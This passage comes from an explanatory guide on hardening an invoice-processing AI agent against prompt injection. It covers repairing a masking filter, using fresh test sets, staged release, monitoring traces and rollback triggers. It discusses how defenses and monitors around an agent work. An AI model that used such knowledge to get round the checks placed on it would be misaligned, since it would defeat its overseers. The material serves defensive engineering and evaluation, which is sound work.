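- Leave a digit string visible if it matches one of the vendor's open orders, and mask all others.
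- Replace each number with a label, such as "number 1", that the order-lookup tool can convert back. The model never sees the number but can still use it.
- Keep the mask, but tell the agent to send the invoice to a clerk whenever a mask covers the order number.

The third option doesn't restore the lost work, but it causes a visible delay instead of a wrong payment. If none of these works, the company can withdraw the filter and protect account numbers in another way. After any of these changes, the company has to repeat the attack tests as well as the benign ones, because a narrower filter may let through something the old one caught.

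### Fresh tasks after every repair

Each time the team repairs the agent and reruns the same benign tasks, a good score becomes slightly weaker evidence that the repair worked. Suppose there are 24 tasks and every repaired version has a true failure rate of 10% per task. Each version then has an 8% chance of passing all 24. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one version does so is 56%, if the results are independent. A team that stops at the first perfect score would then accept an agent no better than the ones it rejected.

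Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. A language model repeatedly rewrote a research agent's prompts, and the software kept the version that scored best on 24 validation tasks. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on those tasks but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about new topics, so about 60% of the apparent gain did not carry over.

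Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to the training questions, but Lumer and colleagues found that these answers didn't raise the score even on those questions. They attribute the gap to choosing the winning prompt using a small set of tasks and an unreliable judge, so keeping answers out of the prompt would not have prevented it.

Gains on the tasks used for tuning sometimes disappear entirely on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes software that repeatedly revises an agent's harness, the prompts and code around the model. On 34 tasks the software had not used, the success rate was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks, and measures improvement only on tasks set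 aside for testing. These studies tried to improve agents rather than harden them, but a team that keeps adjusting a filter until the benign tasks pass is also choosing changes by their results on a particular set of tasks.

Fresh attempts also catch faults that replays miss. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes hardening the software that grades agents. One repair passed replays of 11 known solutions but failed a fresh attempt. Omitting the checks on legitimate work cut benign success from 91.2% to 71.2%.

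The accounts team therefore needs a final group of invoices from vendors not used in earlier tests, in addition to the tasks withheld from its regression suite. It opens this group only when the engineers think the agent is ready. If the agent fails, the team needs another group for the next attempt. New invoices in the same layout may not be different enough. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes a method that changes the test procedure in ways that shouldn't matter and checks whether an improvement survives. For invoices, the team could include some that arrive as attachments instead of in the body of the email.

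### Releasing in stages

Even the final group of invoices can't represent everything the agent will meet. The deployment checklist of Huo and colleagues covers what a company should have ready before release, including a test environment that closely resembles the real one, a way to undo the change, and a list of decisions that need human review. The accounts team could then proceed in stages:

| Stage | What the hardened agent does | Condition for moving on |
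|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Processes copies of live invoices but can't pay or send messages | No serious unexplained difference from the original |
| Small release | Handles a random tenth of vendors, plus half of those with several similar open orders | No wrong payments, and no more invoices in the clerk's queue than the margin allows |
| Half | Handles half of all vendors | The same, for each important kind of invoice |
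| Full | Handles all vendors | Monitoring continues |

The vendors that stay with the original agent form a comparison group. Without it, the team might blame the hardening for a rise in queued invoices that came from a busy month or an update to the model. The team should assign whole vendors at random. The comparison group is still open to attack, so a clerk should approve payments and outgoing messages for both groups during the trial. The team then compares what the agents proposed before the clerk corrected anything.

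The small release includes extra vendors with similar open orders because a random tenth of vendors would contain too few of them. At 20 invoices a month from such vendors, a random tenth would give the hardened agent about two. If the filter misdirected 40% of these invoices, there would be a 36% chance that both went through correctly and the first month showed no problem.

During every stage, software can use the unfiltered email to check the invariants on each payment before it goes out. It should also track how often the agent finishes without paying. Huo and colleagues recommend setting automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and having people who know the work regularly read sample traces. A sudden increase in searches through vendors' open orders would be a good reason to look at the filter.

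Users will notice some problems that the alerts miss. A clerk should be able to report a suspicious payment in one step, with the trace attached automatically so that an engineer can see what happened. Users with access to traces can sometimes document a decline themselves. When Claude Code's quality fell in early 2026, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had become more likely to edit code before researching it (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's later account didn't confirm all her claims, but it closely matched the symptoms she described.

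Such reports depend on people knowing that a safety measure acted. Whenever the filter masks something or a permission limit blocks a call, the agent's report should include a notice such as "The filter hid the order number on this invoice, so it is waiting for a clerk." The company can show this notice to its own staff and keep it out of replies to vendors, so attackers can't use it to probe the defenses.

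The company should also decide in advance what will trigger a reversal. For the filter, one confirmed payment against the wrong order could be enough to send all invoices with masked numbers to a clerk. That stops the damage immediately, and the prompt rule and permission limit can stay in place while the engineers repair the filter.
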